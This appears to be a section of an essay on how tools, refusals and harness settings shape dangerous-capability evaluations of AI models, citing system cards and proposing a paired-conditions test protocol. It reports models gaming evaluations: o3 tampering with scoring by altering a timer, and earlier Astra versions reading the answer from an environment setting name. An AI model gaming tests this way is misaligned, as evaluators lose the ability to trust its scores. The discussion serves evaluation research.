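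OpenAI has only partly done this. The table covers tests from OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Year | Tools in the reported results | Stated reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 2025 | Linux computer with attack software, no browsing | Answers are online |
| Code changes at OpenAI | 2025 | Command line and Python, no browsing | Internal code could leak |
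| Replicating research papers | 2025 | No browsing | The papers are online |
| Hands-on biology knowledge | 2025 | With and without browsing | None given |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | 2026 | Python, local computer, web search | None given |
| Predicting how a virus and its host evolve | 2026 | Python, sequence-analysis tools, specialized biology models | None given |

OpenAI's main argument in 2025 was that a model with a browser can look up an answer instead of working it out. The argument makes sense for threats that depend on finding new weaknesses, but less sense for attacks that use known ones, where an attacker benefits from a model that can find the published method.

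Unpublished questions avoid the problem. OpenAI used such a set to test hands-on biology knowledge, and browsing raised o3's score by 7% but didn't help o4-mini. The set has 60 questions according to the 2026 card, so o3's gain was about four questions if the 7% means percentage points and the set was the same size in 2025.

In another biology test, models look for errors in laboratory protocols. In 2025, the only version to beat the median expert's 42% was o3 with browsing and without its usual training to refuse harmful requests. Browsing may not fully explain its score, and the original questions had been published. Still, a tester who omitted that version would have reported that every model scored below the median expert.

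Astra scored 41.4% on this test in 2026, or 45.4% if its refusals count as correct. Both scores are below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 54%. The card's description of the test doesn't mention tools, although browsing might matter here. The omission probably didn't affect the decision, because OpenAI already treats Astra as having High biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

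Refusals can hide more of a model's ability than missing tools do. On the hands-on biology questions, Astra scored 63.3% as graded, below the 80% threshold, and 90.0% with refusals counted as correct, above it. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. OpenAI has no similar adjustment for missing tools.

The tests for the next level, Critical, give the model more access to tools. Astra had Python and web search, and its predictions about virus shells had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below the threshold of 0.600. A low score is more reassuring when the model had good tools than when it had none. Still, both cards describe their results as a lower bound, because other prompts, longer attempts or a different harness might reveal more capability.

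Tools can also let a model find information about the test that it isn't meant to have. In a protein test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in their computing environment included "single_true".

METR, a research nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had a similar problem with o3 in 2025. METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, so the model must be able to act in a computing environment. According to OpenAI's summary, o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts. In one task, which was to make code run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by altering the timer. METR counted successful cheating as failure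 and estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half. It also said that tests on a finished model give limited assurance, and that testers may need to allow for abilities their methods fail to bring out.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of agents in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, run without the product's extra safeguards. The model had the same tools it has when people use it, but the tests showed how it behaves without those safeguards. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic also used a version of the model with reduced safety training.

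Even a realistic product can limit how much a model helps. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which experts had 16 hours to complete a biology task with Claude Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. But the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tool use and not necessarily to the model's ability.

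### A paired protocol

A tester can separate most of these effects by asking the model the same questions under several conditions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| No tools, and no mention of them | 60% |
| Tools described, but every call returns "unavailable" | 52% |
| Tools working, at most 1 round | 61% |
| Tools working, at most 5 rounds | 74% |
| Tools working, at most 20 rounds | 76% |

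The last four conditions use the same prompt, which doesn't mention the limit. When the model reaches the limit, the harness prompts it for a final answer so that a good attempt isn't marked wrong just because it ran long. The disabled condition also allows 20 rounds.

The tool gap at 20 rounds is 16 points, which combines a loss of 8 from describing tools that don't work with a gain of 24 from making them work. The loss includes any distraction from the description and any time wasted on useless calls. Ma and colleagues instead forbade calls in the prompt. Returning "unavailable" is better here because a ban changes the prompt as well as the tool.

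With identical prompts, the disabled and working conditions can differ only after the model makes its first call. Apart from chance, the 24-point gain is therefore

c · (a₁ − a₀)

where c is the share of attempts with at least one call, a₁ is the accuracy of those attempts when the tools work, and a₀ is their accuracy when the tools don't. If the model calls a tool in 80% of attempts, and these succeed 80% of the time with working tools and 50% without, the gain is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. Attempts without a call should do equally well in both conditions. If they don't, something else has changed in the harness.

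Testing at several limits lets a company find the score that matches its product. If the product allows five rounds, the company should expect 74% accuracy, and raising the limit to 20 would add only two points. Accuracy can also fall as the limit rises, as it did for Zhai and colleagues' untrained model, and testing at a single limit would not reveal this.

Using the same questions in every condition makes the comparison more precise. If tools rescue a share r of the questions and lose a share l, the standard error of the gap with one attempt per question is

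√((r + l − (r − l)²) / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, 24% rescued and 8% lost, it is about 2.4 points. Using a different set of questions for each condition would take roughly 700 per set to match that.

The questions a model answers correctly only with tools are also the ones to check for leaked answers, as Scale did when it looked for searchable questions. This example would have about 120 of them, which one person could read in a few days.

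None of this separates the model's effect from that of its memory settings, so at least the last condition should run again in the harness that customers use. That can be expensive. ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The more restrictive Standard harness cost more at every effort level. For a dangerous-capability test, the tester should remove the effects of leaks and cheating, then compare the highest score from any condition with the threshold, even though picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates ability a little.

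Because the model doesn't know the round limit, a tester can reuse the 20-round run to test the shorter limits, returning to the end of round 1 or round 5 in each attempt and asking for an answer there. Attempts that had already finished by that round need no further work. The tester can start the disabled condition in the same way, from the first call. With closed models, this works only if the API lets the tester resume from an earlier step with the hidden reasoning intact.
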